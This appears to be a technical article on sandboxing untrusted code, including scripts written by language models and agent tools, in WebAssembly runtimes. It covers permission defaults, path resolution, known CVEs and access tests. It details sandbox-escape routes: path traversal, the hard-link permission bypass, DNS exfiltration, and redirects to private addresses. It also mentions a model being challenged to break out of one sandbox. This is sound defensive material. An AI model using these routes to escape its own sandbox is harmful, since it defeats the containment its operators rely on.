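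Databases often ask the operating system to map a file into memory so they can read it like an array. WebAssembly's linear memory has no real equivalent of this, and WASI's C library imitates only the simplest uses. Wasmer's *Release v7.3.0* improved WASIX's version so that it can manage mappings one page at a time. The same release removed Windows support from Wasmer's native compilers, which matters to anyone distributing a desktop application.

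### Recompiling from source

Recompiling is easiest when a program takes in data, computes a result and returns it. Rust, C and Go have mature tools for compiling to WebAssembly, and Go's compiler includes Go's garbage collector in the module. The program keeps its normal language and most of its libraries, but it can't use libraries that exist only as native binaries or operating system features that its chosen version of WASI lacks.

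More runtimes support WASI 0.1 than any other version, but 0.2 is a sensible default for a new tool. Most compilers still target 0.2, and runtimes that support 0.3, including Wasmtime, also run 0.2 components. A developer can start with 0.2 and move to 0.3 when a tool needs to wait for many operations at once.

A program can compile to WebAssembly and still fail when it runs. The Rust guide includes a short program that starts a thread and prints "hi". It compiles, but stops with the message "Not supported" when Wasmtime runs it. Sometimes only one rarely used command needs an unsupported feature, so it's worth running the program's full test suite inside the runtime before promising anything to users.

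### Languages that rely on a garbage collector

Wasmtime 47 turned on WebAssembly's garbage collection instructions by default. Compilers for languages such as Kotlin and Dart can use them, and a module can use them to define its own object and array types. The change also lets the runtime handle exceptions, so compilers no longer have to add a check after every call to see whether it failed. Those checks made modules larger and slowed normal execution.

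Wasmtime's collector divides its memory into two halves. New objects go into one half until it fills up. The collector then copies the objects still in use into the other half and discards the rest. One half is always idle, so a program needs much more memory than its objects in use occupy.

Fitzgerald explains that these objects are stored in a linear memory, and a reference to an object is a 32-bit position in it. Even if a bug in the collector corrupts the objects, a malicious guest can't use them to read the host's memory. This design seems to suit a sandbox, though it may not suit every server. The developers have worked mainly on correctness so far, and Fitzgerald says the collector can't yet match the speed of those in browsers. They designed it for many small instances that each handle a few tasks and are then discarded, which is how a host would normally run plugins.

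A program that compiles to WebAssembly may still need changes before it runs in Wasmtime. Some compilers target browsers and produce modules that import JavaScript functions. Wasmtime doesn't provide these functions, so the developer has to write them or use a compiler that can target WASI.

### Running an interpreter inside the module

A language model often writes a short Python script to answer a question. Compiling each script would be awkward, so the host loads a Python interpreter as a WebAssembly module and passes in the script as text. Both then run inside the sandbox. The module's import list covers only the interpreter, so a reviewer can't use it to tell what a particular script will do. Every script gets the access that the host granted to the interpreter.

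CPython, the standard version of Python, has a WASI build that runs on Wasmtime. It suits scripts that use Python's standard library and packages written entirely in Python, but compiled packages are a problem. A developer whose project relies on componentize-py, a tool that packages Python programs as components, wrote on Hacker News (2026) that C extensions were the main limitation.

Pyodide is a version of CPython for browsers and Node.js, with a large collection of compiled packages. Its maintainers used to build and host more than 300 packages themselves and review each new one by hand. In June, Willison (2026) reported in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* that, since Pyodide 314.0, package authors can publish Pyodide versions directly on PyPI, Python's main package site. The collection should therefore grow faster.

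Pyodide needs a JavaScript engine, so it will not run on Wasmtime. By default it lets Python code call JavaScript. In a web page, this gives a script access to the page. In Node.js, it may give the script access to files and the network, unless the host restricts what JavaScript can do. Anyone who uses Pyodide as a sandbox on a server has to secure Python's access to JavaScript as well as the WebAssembly module.

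MicroPython, a compact version of Python written for small devices, is much easier to embed, and Willison has built a sandbox around it. It can't run NumPy or most other compiled packages. Pydantic's Monty is an even smaller interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. It didn't support classes when Willison compiled it to WebAssembly in February (Willison, 2026, *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*). Willison doubts that this matters for agents, because a model that gets an error about classes can rewrite its script without them. That seems right for short scripts that a model writes on the spot, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to run an existing program.

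### WASIX and the claim that Python has no limits

WASIX is for programs that need more Unix features than WASI provides. The developer recompiles the program with WASIX's own tools, which include a modified LLVM compiler, and runs the result on Wasmer. At launch, *Announcing WASIX* said that Wasmer, the company behind it, expected other runtimes to adopt WASIX soon. The project's website still describes WASIX as powered by Wasmer, so a team that chooses WASIX should assume it is also choosing Wasmer as its runtime.

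Python has benefited most from this work. In *Introducing Greenlet support for Python in WebAssembly*, Akbary describes how Wasmer made greenlets work, which are lightweight threads that each need their own stack. The database library SQLAlchemy depends on them. WebAssembly has a proposal for switching between stacks, but Wasmtime's unfinished version works only on Linux with x86-64 processors. Wasmer instead added functions that create a suspended task, switch to it and destroy it. Akbary warns that the related interface for host programs is very likely to change.

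In a talk that month, *WebAssembly, Python, and the Future of AI Sandboxing*, Akbary (2026) presented Python on Wasmer as running "without limitations" and with "zero modifications". The slides cite support for greenlets, threads and subprocesses as evidence. According to the talk, Pyodide supports none of them. Wasmer has good grounds for the claim about these three features.

According to Akbary's account of dynamic linking, every Python package with compiled code needs a WASIX build. A 2025 list from WASIX includes about 30 packages, among them NumPy, pandas, Matplotlib and Pydantic, but not SciPy or PyTorch. That autumn, in *Python on the Edge*, Akbary called Python support on Wasmer's hosting service a beta and promised PyTorch and the data library Polars "soon". The WASIX package index has since grown to 435 packages. This is probably enough for many web services and data scripts, but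 a single missing package can stop a program from running, so a developer should look up each compiled dependency by name and version before choosing WASIX.

Users on Hacker News raised other doubts when Wasmer announced the beta. One waited around ten minutes for Python to start for the first time, though Liška reports that Wasmer 7 cut Python's compile time from about 90 seconds to about 10. Another wondered whether containers or lightweight virtual machines would be simpler and less restrictive. A third objected that containers would require ordinary users to install Docker first, which is a fair reason to prefer a sandbox that comes as a library.

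Wasmer's later description is more careful than the slides. Akbary's *Wasmer SDK* (September 2026) introduces a library that runs Python, PHP, Postgres and Node.js programs inside another application. It says that Wasmer is not a full Linux virtual machine and that programs may need changes if they use functions WASIX lacks, such as direct hardware access, kernel modules or unsupported system calls. "Without limitations" is therefore roughly true of the Python language and its standard ways of running tasks, but false of the packages and hardware that many Python programs depend on.

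### Emulating a whole machine

An emulator can run the original binary unchanged. container2wasm takes a container image, which holds a program and the Linux files it needs, and packs it into a module with an emulator and a Linux kernel. The emulator reads each x86 instruction as data and updates a simulated processor. When the program makes a system call, the emulated kernel handles it inside linear memory. To the host, the module is an ordinary WebAssembly guest with an ordinary list of imports.

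Running the program on Linux inside an emulator removes most of the obstacles. Processes, signals and shared libraries work because a real Linux kernel manages them. The program can also generate machine code as it runs, since the emulator can read new instructions as easily as old ones. However, the program runs much more slowly, because the emulator may need many steps for each original instruction. The kernel, the files it keeps in memory and the program must all fit in the guest's memory, and the program still can't use a graphics processor unless someone builds a bridge to one.

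Boxer also starts from a container definition and produces a WebAssembly package. *Distro for Linux for WebAssembly* compiles Linux programs for a WebAssembly version of Linux, so it doesn't need to emulate a processor. This should be faster than emulation, but it again requires recompiling every program. Emulation makes most sense for an old tool whose source code is lost and that runs so rarely that its slowness doesn't matter.

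### Three programs

A JSON formatter written in Rust takes in untidy text and returns the same data with regular spacing. It needs no files, network or other programs, so the developer can recompile it and run it on Wasmtime, Wasmer or WasmEdge. If the host passes the text in and takes the result back directly, Rust's bare WebAssembly target is enough, and the module needs no imports from WASI. If the formatter were built as a command-line program instead, the host would have to decide how to handle files, environment variables and sockets, because WASI's standard interfaces for such programs include all three.

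If the formatter splits large files among several threads, the developer should still check that it has a single-threaded mode. The developer should also check that very large inputs fit in memory, because the parsed data can take up several times as much space as the text. Neither issue is likely to stop the project, and the formatter is an excellent candidate for WebAssembly.

**A Python script that uses NumPy** can run as WebAssembly, but not on every runtime. CPython's plain WASI build is a poor choice because NumPy is a compiled package. Wasmer has a WASIX build of NumPy, and Pyodide has one for JavaScript hosts. If the script also needs SciPy, Pyodide is the safer choice because Anaconda's *scipy* lists ready-made Pyodide versions. Pyodide is also easier on Windows because Wasmer's *Python SDK* provides its library only for macOS and Linux.

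The next limit is memory. NumPy normally stores a number in 8 bytes, so the 4 GiB available holds at most about 537 million numbers. A script that keeps four arrays of equal length, including temporary copies made during calculations, can have at most about 134 million numbers in each, minus the space taken by the interpreter and its libraries. That is plenty for a company's monthly sales figures but too little for a large set of satellite images. A script that trains a model with PyTorch on a graphics processor should run outside WebAssembly.

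**A coding agent with a shell, git and a compiler** works mostly by starting other programs, which WASI cannot support without many custom host functions. WASIX supports more of this work. Its website lists bash, git, curl, Python and SQLite among the software that runs on it, so an agent can search a small repository, edit files and commit the changes.

The compiler is harder to run inside the sandbox. WASIX's own compiler package installs on macOS or Linux, outside the sandbox. Wasmer published a WebAssembly build of the C compiler Clang in 2024, but that compiler produces WebAssembly, so the agent would be testing a different build from the one its users will run. A typical project also needs a package manager, a test framework and perhaps a local database, and someone has to port each of them. In *WASIX Package Repository*, the developer xtyxtyx describes porting a program by adapting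 its existing Linux build recipe for WASIX and adding patches where needed. Even nano, a small text editor, has its own patches. A coding agent may ask for a new tool every few minutes, and nobody can port all of them in advance.

WebAssembly is therefore unsuitable for general programming work, and a container or small virtual machine is the better place for the shell and compiler. The agent's narrower tools can still run as WebAssembly. A formatter, a document converter or a script that summarises test results needs neither a shell nor a compiler, and each can have its own sandbox with only the access it needs.

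## Granting access to files, the network and other resources

The host has to decide what a WebAssembly tool can reach. For example, a tool might add up the sales figures in a folder of CSV files and post the total to a company's web server. It needs to read one folder and send one number to one address. A WebAssembly guest starts with neither permission, and the host can grant them in several ways, some of which give the tool far more access than it needs.

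### Leaving an interface out or supplying it empty

A host limits access by choosing which functions to put in the linker and what those functions can act on.

A host can block file access by leaving out WASI's filesystem functions, but then a component that imports them can't start. If the host instead supplies the functions but no directories, the component starts normally, and each attempt to open a file returns an error that the component can handle.

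Leaving functions out is safer but breaks more programs. Standard compilers often add file functions to a command-line program that never opens a file, so the developer may have to rebuild it. Leaving them out is safer because every function the host supplies is host code that a hostile guest can call with unexpected arguments. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* lists two flaws in Wasmtime's version of `fd_renumber`, a WASI 0.1 function that changes the number a program uses for an open file. A guest without WASI functions could not have triggered either flaw. One, from 2025, let a guest crash the host, and the other, from 2026, left resources open in the host after the guest had finished with them.

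Withholding one kind of access is easiest with components, because they import each kind separately. A host can add the interfaces one at a time. An example in Wasmtime's *filesystem.rs* links an interface for files but not for sockets or clocks.

### What a guest gets by default

Many hosts add all of WASI and then adjust its settings. Wasmtime's *WasiCtxBuilder*, the guide to the object that holds these settings, gives the following defaults:

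| Resource | Default in Wasmtime's library | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | No directories | `preopened_dir`, once per directory |
| Environment variables | None | `env` for one, `inherit_env` for all |
| Command-line arguments | None | `arg` for one, `inherit_args` for all |
| Standard input | Closed | `inherit_stdin` |
| Standard output and errors | Wasmtime discards the text | `inherit_stdout`, `inherit_stderr` |
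| Network addresses | None | `socket_addr_check` for some, `inherit_network` for all |
| Name lookups | Off | `allow_ip_name_lookup` |
| Clocks | The host's real clocks | `wall_clock`, `monotonic_clock` |
| Random numbers | A generator with a fresh random seed | `secure_random` |

Only clocks and random numbers give the guest anything real. A clock lets a malicious plugin behave well during review and change its behaviour after a certain date. It also helps with the timing attacks described earlier. A host can instead supply a clock that always shows the same time, which also makes tests repeatable. Replacing the random numbers with predictable ones is a bad idea outside tests, because the guest may use them to create keys.

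The settings that begin with `inherit` deserve the most attention in a code review. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, and `inherit_env` copies all of the host's variables into the guest. Wasmer has an equivalent option, `--forward-host-env`, which a user can also turn on by setting the environment variable `FORWARD_HOST_ENV`. A line in someone's shell profile could therefore expose all their variables, even if the command that starts the guest doesn't include the option.

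### How the runtime resolves a path

Suppose the host grants the guest access to the folder `/srv/reports` as `/data`. Wasmtime immediately opens the folder with the host's own rights and stores the resulting handle beside that name as a preopen (*ctx.rs*).

The tool then tries to open `/data/2026/june.csv`. The standard library compiled into the guest compares this path with the names of the preopens, finds `/data`, and passes its handle and the remaining path, `2026/june.csv`, to the runtime. The runtime looks for `2026` inside the folder the handle refers to, and then for `june.csv` inside `2026`. The guest never needs the folder's path on the host, `/srv/reports`.

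A hostile guest can skip the standard library and pass the runtime any path it likes, so the runtime has to check each part of the path. Rust Digger's *path resolution*, a copy of WASI's rules, describes how the runtime keeps a list of the folders it has entered. When it reaches `..`, which means "the folder above", it removes the last folder from the list. If the list is already empty, the path would lead outside the sandbox, so the runtime returns an "access denied" error. The Wasmtime developer sunfishcode gave the same rule in a 2022 discussion on the Bytecode Alliance's developer forum, saying that `foo/..` is fine but `../foo` is not.

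Symbolic links are small files that redirect to another path. The runtime has to apply its rules to the redirected path too, or a link inside the folder could lead anywhere. For the `/data` preopen, the results should be:

| Path after the handle | What is there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `june.csv` | An ordinary file | Opens |
| `2026/../june.csv` | The same file by a longer route | Opens |
| `../payroll.csv` | A file beside the folder | Error |
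| `/etc/passwd` | An absolute path | Error |
| `latest.csv` | A link to `2026/june.csv` | Opens |
| `old.csv` | A link to `/srv/archive/old.csv` | Error |
| `copy.csv` | A link to `/srv/reports/june.csv` | Error |

In the last row, the runtime refuses a link to a file that the guest can already read, because the link contains an absolute path. In 2023 a Wasmtime user reported to the Bytecode Alliance that such a link failed even after the user had granted access to the whole host filesystem. A developer suspected that the ban on absolute links was the cause and suggested a relative link. Changing the link is better than granting a larger folder, which exposes more files and doesn't fix the error.

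If the runtime checks a path and then opens it, another program could swap a folder for a symbolic link in between. On Linux, a runtime can avoid this with `openat2`, a system call that makes the kernel check and open the path in one operation. Other systems lack an exact equivalent, so it is best not to grant access to a folder that another untrusted program can write to at the same time.

Path rules can't detect hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, with no redirection for the runtime to follow. If someone has hard-linked a private file into `/srv/reports`, the guest can read it like any other file there.

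Overlapping grants can also expose a folder that a developer meant to hide. A developer might grant `/srv/reports` as `/data` and an empty folder as `/data/private`, hoping that the empty folder will hide the real `private` folder. *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, an issue report from June 2026, shows that this doesn't work. In tests on Wasmtime 46.0.0, a program that used the full path reached the replacement folder, but a program that first opened the outer folder and then looked inside it reached the original. This follows from WASI's design, in which each preopen, or granted folder, is an independent handle. The report therefore doesn't call it a bug, but proposes that Wasmtime warn about overlapping names. The safe way to hide a folder is to keep it outside the one being granted.

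### The CSV tool on the command line

The tool itself is short. Each line of a file ends in an amount in cents, and the tool prints the sum:

```rust
use std::fs;

fn main() {
    let mut total: i64 = 0;
    for entry in fs::read_dir("/data").unwrap() {
        let path = entry.unwrap().path();
        if path.extension().is_some_and(|e| e == "csv") {
            for line in fs::read_to_string(&path).unwrap().lines() {
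                let cents = line.rsplit(',').next().unwrap();
                total += cents.trim().parse::<i64>().unwrap();
            }
        }
    }
    println!("{total}");
}
```

The command `cargo build --release --target wasm32-wasip1` compiles it to a module for WASI 0.1, which all three runtimes accept. These commands grant the folder in Wasmtime, Wasmer and WasmEdge:

```
wasmtime run --dir /srv/reports::/data csv_total.wasm
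wasmer run csv_total.wasm --volume /srv/reports:/data
wasmedge --dir /data:/srv/reports:readonly csv_total.wasm
```

The commands look alike but differ in ways that cause mistakes. Wasmtime and Wasmer put the host's folder first, while WasmEdge puts the guest's name for it first. Wasmtime puts two colons between them. Its options must come before the module name, because Wasmtime passes everything after that name to the guest as arguments. If `--dir` comes after the module name, the tool starts but finds no folder. Older Wasmer tutorials use `--dir` or `--mapdir`, which Wasmer removed in version 7. On Windows, WasmEdge 0.18.1 and earlier misparse the colon in `C:\`, so the user has to change into the folder first and grant `.`.

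Only the WasmEdge command makes the folder read-only. As of June 2026, Wasmtime's command-line program gave full file permissions on every preopen, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026). Users had asked for a read-only option by December 2024, when Bytecode Alliance developers were discussing what to call it. Wasmer 7.3.0's help text lists no read-only form of `--volume` either. With these two commands, the operating system has to protect the files. For instance, the user can run the program under an account that can read the folder but can't write to it.

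The tool still has to post its total. It doesn't need network access for that, because another program can do the posting:

```
wasmtime run --dir /srv/reports::/data csv_total.wasm \
  | curl --data-binary @- https://totals.example.com/csv
```

The same final step works with the other two runtimes. The guest only prints text, and curl, an ordinary program outside the sandbox, sends it to a fixed address. Curl does not follow redirects by default.

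The command that handles the output now needs the same care as a host function. If a developer stored the output in a variable and wrote `--data "$total"` instead, a malicious tool could print `@` followed by the path of a private key. Curl treats a value that begins with `@` as the name of a file to send, and it runs with the developer's full rights, so it would upload the key. The version above avoids this because it always reads the data from the pipe, but it can still send anything the tool prints, including the complete contents of the CSV files.

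### The same tool in a host program

An application with plugins can use a narrower channel. In place of `println!`, the guest calls a host function that accepts one number:

```rust
#[link(wasm_import_module = "host")]
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn post_total(cents: i64) -> i32;
}
```

The last line of `main` becomes `unsafe { post_total(total) };`. The host program, written with Wasmtime's library and the HTTP library reqwest, grants the folder and defines the function:

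```rust
use reqwest::{blocking::Client, redirect::Policy};
use wasmtime::{Engine, Linker, Module, Result, Store};
use wasmtime_wasi::{p1, FsPerms, WasiCtxBuilder};

fn main() -> Result<()> {
    let client = Client::builder().redirect(Policy::none()).build()?;
    let wasi = WasiCtxBuilder::new()
        .preopened_dir("/srv/reports", "/data", FsPerms::ReadOnly)?
        .build_p1();

    let engine = Engine::default();
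    let module = Module::from_file(&engine, "csv_total.wasm")?;
    let mut linker = Linker::new(&engine);
    p1::add_to_linker_sync(&mut linker, |ctx| ctx)?;
    linker.func_wrap("host", "post_total", move |cents: i64| -> i32 {
        let reply = client
            .post("https://totals.example.com/csv")
            .body(cents.to_string())
            .send();
        matches!(reply, Ok(r) if r.status().is_success()) as i32
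    })?;

    let mut store = Store::new(&engine, wasi);
    let tool = linker.instantiate(&mut store, &module)?;
    tool.get_typed_func::<(), ()>(&mut store, "_start")?
        .call(&mut store, ())
}
```

This grant is read-only. Under Wasmtime's `FsPerms`, the guest can read every file in the folder and its subfolders, along with details such as sizes and dates, but it can't change, create or delete anything. The exact code depends on the Wasmtime version. Version 45.0.2 still has separate permissions for directories (`DirPerms`) and files (`FilePerms`) instead of the single `FsPerms`.

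The guest can't choose the web address, add headers or follow a redirect. If the server requires a password, the host can add it to the request without showing it to the guest. A malicious guest can still hide data in the number it passes to the host, but each call carries only 64 bits. Sending out a whole file would take many calls, so the host should accept only one call per run.

This version of the module will not start from Wasmtime's command line, which supplies only WASI functions. In Wasmer or WasmEdge, a developer would write the equivalent host function with that runtime's library.

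### Defaults in the three runtimes

| | Wasmtime's library | Wasmer 7.3.0 command | WasmEdge 0.18.1 command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directories | None | None | Only those in `--dir` |
| Rights in a granted directory | The host chooses | No read-only option | Read and write, unless `:readonly` |
| Environment variables | None | Only those in `--env`, or all with `--forward-host-env` | Only those in `--env` |
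| TCP and UDP | No address allowed | Off without `--net` | No switch in the list of options |

Wasmtime's guide is inconsistent about sockets. Its summary describes TCP and UDP as allowed by default, but the entries for the individual settings describe them as disabled. Either way, the default address check rejects every address.

WasmEdge needs more caution. Its command has an option to permit Unix-domain sockets, `--allow-af-unix`, but none to turn TCP and UDP on or off. Since WasmEdge has its own socket functions, anyone who runs untrusted code with this command should assume that the guest can connect to the internet until a test shows otherwise. If it can, running WasmEdge in a container without network access would block those connections. `--forbidden-plugin` excludes a plug-in by name, which is useful if someone has installed the one that runs operating system commands.

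### When the guest needs its own connections

A host function works well for one fixed request. But existing programs often contain their own network code, which may take too long to rewrite. The host then needs an allowlist of destinations the guest may contact.

In Wasmtime, the host supplies a function that approves or rejects each address. For a component that may connect to a single server, it could look like this, where `builder` is a `WasiCtxBuilder`:

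```rust
let server: SocketAddr = "203.0.113.10:443".parse()?;
builder.allow_tcp(true).allow_udp(false);
builder.socket_addr_check(move |addr, how| {
    let ok = addr == server && matches!(how, SocketAddrUse::TcpConnect);
    Box::pin(async move { ok })
});
```

The second argument, `how`, distinguishes outgoing connections from other uses, such as waiting for incoming ones. The shortcut `inherit_network` installs a check that allows everything, including incoming connections. If a host also offers WASI's separate HTTP interface, its developers should test whether the same check applies to HTTP requests, because the host opens those connections on the guest's behalf.

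In Wasmer, a filter on the command line does a similar job:

```
wasmer run csv_post.wasm --volume /srv/reports:/data \
  --net=dns:allow=totals.example.com:443
```

Without a filter, `--net` gives the guest access to the host's whole network and forwards the guest's listening ports. For programs that only make web requests, Wasmer recommends `--http-client`, which limits the kind of traffic but allows access to all domains by default. For the CSV tool, the filtered `--net` is much more restrictive.

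**Host names** are hard to check because a connection goes to an IP address. Wasmtime's check receives only the address and port. Wasmer accepts names but turns each name rule into a rule for outgoing IP connections, according to maminrayej (2024), who wrote the filter. Large hosting services put thousands of websites behind one address. If `totals.example.com` uses such a service, allowing its address may also let the guest reach an attacker's site on the same service. A host function that makes the HTTPS request itself avoids this problem because the host sets both the name and the address.

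Matching rules also differ between products. According to the *Network Policy* documentation for Wasmrun, a smaller project, a rule for `example.com` also covers every subdomain, a rule without a port covers all ports, and denials override permissions. Wasmer's examples use an asterisk to include subdomains. Copying a list from one product to another could therefore allow far more access than intended. Wasmrun also treats `evil.com.`, with a final dot, the same as `evil.com`. Both names lead to the same server, so a filter that compares them as plain text would miss a blocked site.

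**Redirects** are a risk when the host makes requests for the guest. A server can respond by pointing to another address, and many HTTP libraries follow it automatically. If the host checks only the first address, an allowed server can redirect the host to any other. The host program above turns redirects off. A host that needs them should check every new address as if the guest had asked for it directly. When the guest opens its own sockets, it needs a new connection to follow a redirect to another server, and the runtime checks that connection too.

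The host needs a separate rule for private addresses because it may be able to reach machines that the public internet cannot, such as a database on `127.0.0.1`, a printer on `192.168.1.20` or the service at `169.254.169.254` that gives credentials to programs in many cloud systems. An attacker can register a domain name and point it at any of these. The host should therefore look up the name, reject the result if it is private, and connect to the address it checked, since a second lookup may return a different one. IPv6 also has private ranges and can express IPv4 addresses, so the host must treat `::ffff:127.0.0.1` as `127.0.0.1`.

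A guest can leak data through name lookups alone, without opening a connection. For example, if it looks up `4921.attacker.example`, the attacker's name server receives the number 4921. Wasmtime disables lookups by default, and a host can leave them disabled if it resolves the names the guest needs.

### How the permission layer has failed

With these flaws, the guest stays within its linear memory and calls only the functions it was given, but one of those functions does more than the host intended. They differ from compiler bugs that can let a guest escape its memory.

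Wasmtime had two flaws in June 2026 that undermined read-only access. GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-47261 describes the first, which let a guest erase the contents of files that the host had marked as read-only. When Wasmtime checked permissions, it didn't count emptying a file as writing to it. The flaw affected only hosts that let the guest change a directory but not the files in it. A one-line fix arrived in versions 24.0.9, 36.0.10 and 44.0.2.

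The second flaw involved hard links. Wasmtime determined a file's permissions from the preopen through which the guest opened it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), when a guest created a hard link or renamed a file, Wasmtime checked the directory permissions but not whether the file permissions of the source and destination preopens matched. If a host granted `/data` as read-only and a writable `/out` for results, a guest could therefore give a file from `/data` a second name in `/out` and overwrite it there. GitLab lists WASI 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as affected.

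RustSec's *WASI hard links and renames bypass wasmtime-wasi's FilePerms for destination* (2026) rates this flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium) and lists 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3 and 46.0.1 as the first fixed versions. Updating to 36.0.10 for the first flaw therefore didn't fix the second. The medium rating is reasonable in general, since the guest couldn't read anything new, but the flaw would be serious for a host that relied on read-only access to protect its configuration files.

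The newer `FsPerms` has only two values, read-only and read-write, so a host can no longer create the mix of permissions that the first flaw needed. The host can still grant a read-only folder beside a writable one. Placing the output folder on a separate filesystem adds protection against a similar bug, because a hard link can't connect two filesystems. Denying the host process write access to the input files also helps.

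Earlier faults were in path resolution. In September 2024 a user told Bytecode Alliance developers that Wasmtime handled `..` wrongly in some paths, seemingly only on macOS. sunfishcode reproduced the problem in cap-std, a Rust library that implements WASI's path rules. A runtime that passes tests on one operating system may therefore still fail on another. The 2023 Wasmer advisory mentioned earlier described a more basic failure that let guests reach files outside the sandbox.

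Wasmer also corrected a default in February 2023, when the developer Christoph Herzog changed its command so that WASIX programs could use the network only with `--net`. According to Wasmer's record of the change, leaving the network open would break the company's "sandboxing promise". Earlier versions might not block connections.

Some software supports WASI without offering a secure sandbox. Node.js's experimental `node:wasi` module accepts preopens and environment variables much as Wasmtime does, but Node.js' *WebAssembly System Interface (WASI)* tells users "do not rely on it to run untrusted code". It explains that the module lacks the full filesystem protections of some other runtimes and may never get them. nodejs.cn's *安全*, a bilingual copy of the documentation, adds that programs can use various techniques to escape the filesystem restrictions. Preopens work as expected with ordinary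 programs, so a developer who tests only those could easily conclude that the module is secure.

wazero, a runtime for programs written in Go, had a similar gap in 2024. ncruces (2024), in *Implement proper path resolution*, opened an issue to track the work of adding WASI's path rules. Before relying on any runtime's preopens, it's worth checking whether its developers treat an escape from them as a security flaw.

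### Access tests

A sandbox that runs the tool correctly may still grant too much, so the developer also needs tests in which the guest tries something forbidden. A small probe program can take the tool's place and run with exactly the same grants:

```rust
fn main() {
    for path in ["/etc/passwd", "/data/../canary.txt", "/data/link.txt"] {
        let result = std::fs::read_to_string(path);
        println!("{path}: {:?}", result.map(|text| text.len()));
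    }
    println!("{:?}", std::env::vars().collect::<Vec<_>>());
}
```

Before running the guest, the developer creates a file called `canary.txt` beside the granted folder, puts a symbolic link to it, named `link.txt`, inside the folder, and sets an unusual environment variable in the host. All three reads should return an error, and the list of variables should be empty or contain only those the host chose to pass. A length such as `Ok(12)` means the guest has read a file it shouldn't have access to.

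The test with `/etc/passwd` proves the least because the guest's own standard library usually finds no matching preopened directory and fails before the request reaches the runtime. A hostile guest would skip the library and call the runtime directly. The other two paths begin with `/data`, so they do test the runtime.

Further tests cover writing and the network. They should run on a copy of the folder, with a small server on the host that records every connection:

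| The guest tries to | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Change, empty, rename or delete a file in `/data` | An error, and identical files afterwards | A different checksum or a file of zero bytes |
| Link a file from `/data` into a writable folder | An error | A second name for the file in that folder |
| Change a file's date in `/data` | An error | A new date |
| Connect to `127.0.0.1` or to another port on the allowed server | An error | An entry in the test server's log |
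| Follow a redirect from the allowed server to the test server | An error or the redirect itself | An entry in the test server's log |
| Look up an unrelated name | An error | An IP address |
| Import a function called `delete_file` | The module does not start | The module starts |

The developer should rely on the checksums and the server's log more than on the guest's messages, because a function can return an error after it has already done the damage. The exact error code matters less. WASI's definition calls for a "read-only" error when a guest tries to change something through a directory handle that doesn't allow changes, while Wasmtime's code returns "not permitted" when a guest tries to change dates under a read-only grant. Either is acceptable if the file stays the same. A host crash also counts as a failure, even if the guest gained nothing.

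At least one test has to check that permitted operations succeed, so the real tool should read a known file and post the right total under the same settings. Otherwise a typing mistake can go unnoticed. If Wasmtime's `--dir` option comes after the module's name, for example, the guest has no folder at all, so every forbidden file operation fails and the sandbox appears to be set up correctly. The full set of tests is worth repeating after each runtime update and on every operating system the application supports.

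## Building plugins and agent tools on the sandbox

A host can limit what a guest reaches, but its developer still has to decide which functions to offer the guest, how long to keep each instance and whether to give the guest any passwords. These decisions depend partly on whether the guest's code comes from a plugin author, a package registry or the language model itself.

### A Python sandbox for Datasette

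Datasette is Willison's open-source program for exploring and publishing databases. Its plugins are ordinary Python code with all of the application's privileges, so a faulty or malicious plugin can leak private data. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison (2026) describes a safer way to run such code, using a package called micropython-wasm that runs a Python interpreter inside a WebAssembly module. A plugin for Datasette's agent already uses the package to run code that a model has written.

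Willison had six requirements for a sandbox package. It had to install from PyPI without extra steps, limit memory and processor time, control access to files, control access to the network, and let the application offer selected functions to the sandboxed code. It also had to be robust, documented and supported, because Willison had seen many sandbox projects whose authors warned that they no longer maintained them.

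Wasmtime's Python library installs easily and can enforce the limits. The module is only 362 KB, including 78 lines of C that let scripts call host functions. Keeping variables between calls was harder, because this build of MicroPython starts, runs one script and stops. Willison solved this by giving it a script that never finishes. The script calls a host function that waits until the application has new code. The script then runs that code, reports the result through a second host function and waits again. If one call sets `x = 10` and the next adds 5 to `x`, the result is 15.

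Willison doesn't yet recommend the package to people unwilling to take a significant risk. It is an alpha release, and a coding agent wrote much of it, including the C code. Willison has read the C code, tested it heavily and challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, which it had not managed by June 2026. That failure is weak evidence of safety, although language models can help find sandbox flaws. According to the Bytecode Alliance, Wasmtime's developers used tools based on language models to find 11 of the 12 flaws they fixed in April 2026.

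A serious mistake in the C could corrupt the interpreter and make it call host functions with the wrong arguments, so Willison is slightly too optimistic when he argues that it could at worst make the WebAssembly code fail with an exception. The worst outcome depends on what the host functions can do. If the only one returns today's date, there is little to worry about.

### Compiler plugins in Next.js

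Next.js, a framework for building websites, uses a compiler called SWC that accepts plugins as WebAssembly modules. A plugin receives a program's parsed source code and returns a changed version, for example one without debugging messages. In April 2026, Next.js replaced Wasmer with Wasmtime as the runtime for these plugins.

Next.js' *Replace wasmer with wasmtime for SWC plugin WASM engine* gives practical reasons for the switch. Wasmer's build options conflicted with each other, and it made the program larger. The developers considered Wasmtime faster and smaller, and SWC already offered a connection to it, so they could stop maintaining their own. On Macs with Apple processors, the compressed download shrank from 30.9 MB to 29.4 MB. CodSpeed's *Replace wasmer with wasmtime for SWC plugin WASM engine*, a performance report on the change, shows practically no difference in 17 benchmarks.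 These benchmarks measure whole builds and code analysis, so individual plugins may still run faster.

Security was not among the reasons for the change, so it reflects maintenance concerns more than a difference in how well the runtimes isolate code. It does affect security updates, because Next.js now gets Wasmtime through SWC's package instead of listing it as a direct dependency, and so has to wait for SWC before moving to a new major version.

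The sandbox also protects only the machine that builds the website. A malicious compiler plugin doesn't need to open a file to add a script that steals visitors' passwords, because compiler plugins are designed to change the website's code. Developers can catch this only by reviewing the plugin or its output.

### Wassette and tools from a registry

An agent's model needs a description of each tool it can use. Under MCP, the client (a coding assistant, for example) first requests a server's list of tools, which includes each tool's name, description and argument schema. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call, and the result is added to the model's input.

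Wassette, which Microsoft introduced in August 2025, is an MCP server that runs components as tools. The components need no MCP code, because Wassette generates the tool list from their typed interfaces. It can fetch components from OCI registries, which also store container images.

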